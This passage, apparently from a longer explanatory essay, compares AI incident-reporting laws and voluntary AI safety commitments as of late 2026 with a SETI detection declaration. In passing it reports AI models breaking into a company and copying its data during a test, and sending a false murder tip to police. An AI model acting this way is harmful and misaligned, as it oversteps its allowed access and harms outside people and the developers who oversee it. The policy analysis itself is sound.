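Even with all this access, the company could not find a single root cause. It has some evidence for its hypothesis that newer training has reduced the biased reasoning. An alien civilisation would be far harder to understand than a program whose maker has access to all its parameters.

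### Laws on reporting AI incidents

Three laws give AI developers what the Declaration cannot give astronomers, a duty to report with a penalty behind it.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which most of the large developers have signed, gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Act's reporting duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

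California's act gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

These laws probably would not have covered the events of 2026. California's definition includes injuries or deaths from loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophe, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. On the published facts, a model that breaks into a company and copies several hundred rows of its data meets none of these conditions. The European definition is broader because it includes serious harm to property, but the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes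 on the market. Lawyers could argue about whether a test that accidentally reaches the real internet still qualifies.

The deadlines run from discovery, like the Declaration's. If New York's 72-hour limit had applied to the false murder tip, Anthropic would have had to report it by 1 October instead of 7 October. That is still 75 days after the model sent the tip, and the report would have gone to a state office, not the police. California keeps such reports out of public records and plans only an anonymised annual summary, so its law serves the authorities far better than the public or the victims.

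### Voluntary and international commitments

On 29 September 2026 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. President Trump called it "morally binding", ABC News reported. In December 2026 Reuters reported that the White House had since announced deadlines: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

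Fixed dates avoid disputes over what counts as AGI or as an incident, but these two dates are in an odd order because companies are to choose their auditors before there are standards to audit against. The auditors' independence will depend on terms like those METR has had to negotiate, including who may veto a report.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is more international and less specific. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. According to a report in The Next Web that month, the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

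Two weeks later, as Al Jazeera reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight.

The table sets these measures beside the Declaration, as they stood in early December 2026.

| | Status | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SETI Declaration | Adopted June 2026, voluntary | Confirmed detection | UN Secretary-General, scientists, the public, listed bodies | "Promptly" | None |
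| EU AI Act | In force | Serious incident | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | In force | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | From 1 January 2027 | Safety incident | State office | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
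| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | None, works by dates | Outside auditors | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| Paris Call | Signed, voluntary | Serious incident | Not clearly specified | None | None |
| UN Secretary-General's call | A request to states | None yet | None yet | November 2027 for the framework | None |

Only the three laws have all four elements, and all three are about reporting. None of the measures specifies who should be consulted before a developer resumes work after a serious incident, let alone who would vote or what majority would be enough. Asteroid planning has about the same gap. The lack of a known counterpart can't explain the gap in the AI measures, since the models had already written to the maintainer and to the police.

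Guterres's proposal is the most likely to fill the gap, because a global framework could include a procedure for consultation. States have until November 2027 to write the framework. In 1996 they could not agree on who should introduce a draft about extraterrestrials, and two of the governments they most need, the United States and China, stayed out of the much weaker commitment in Paris.
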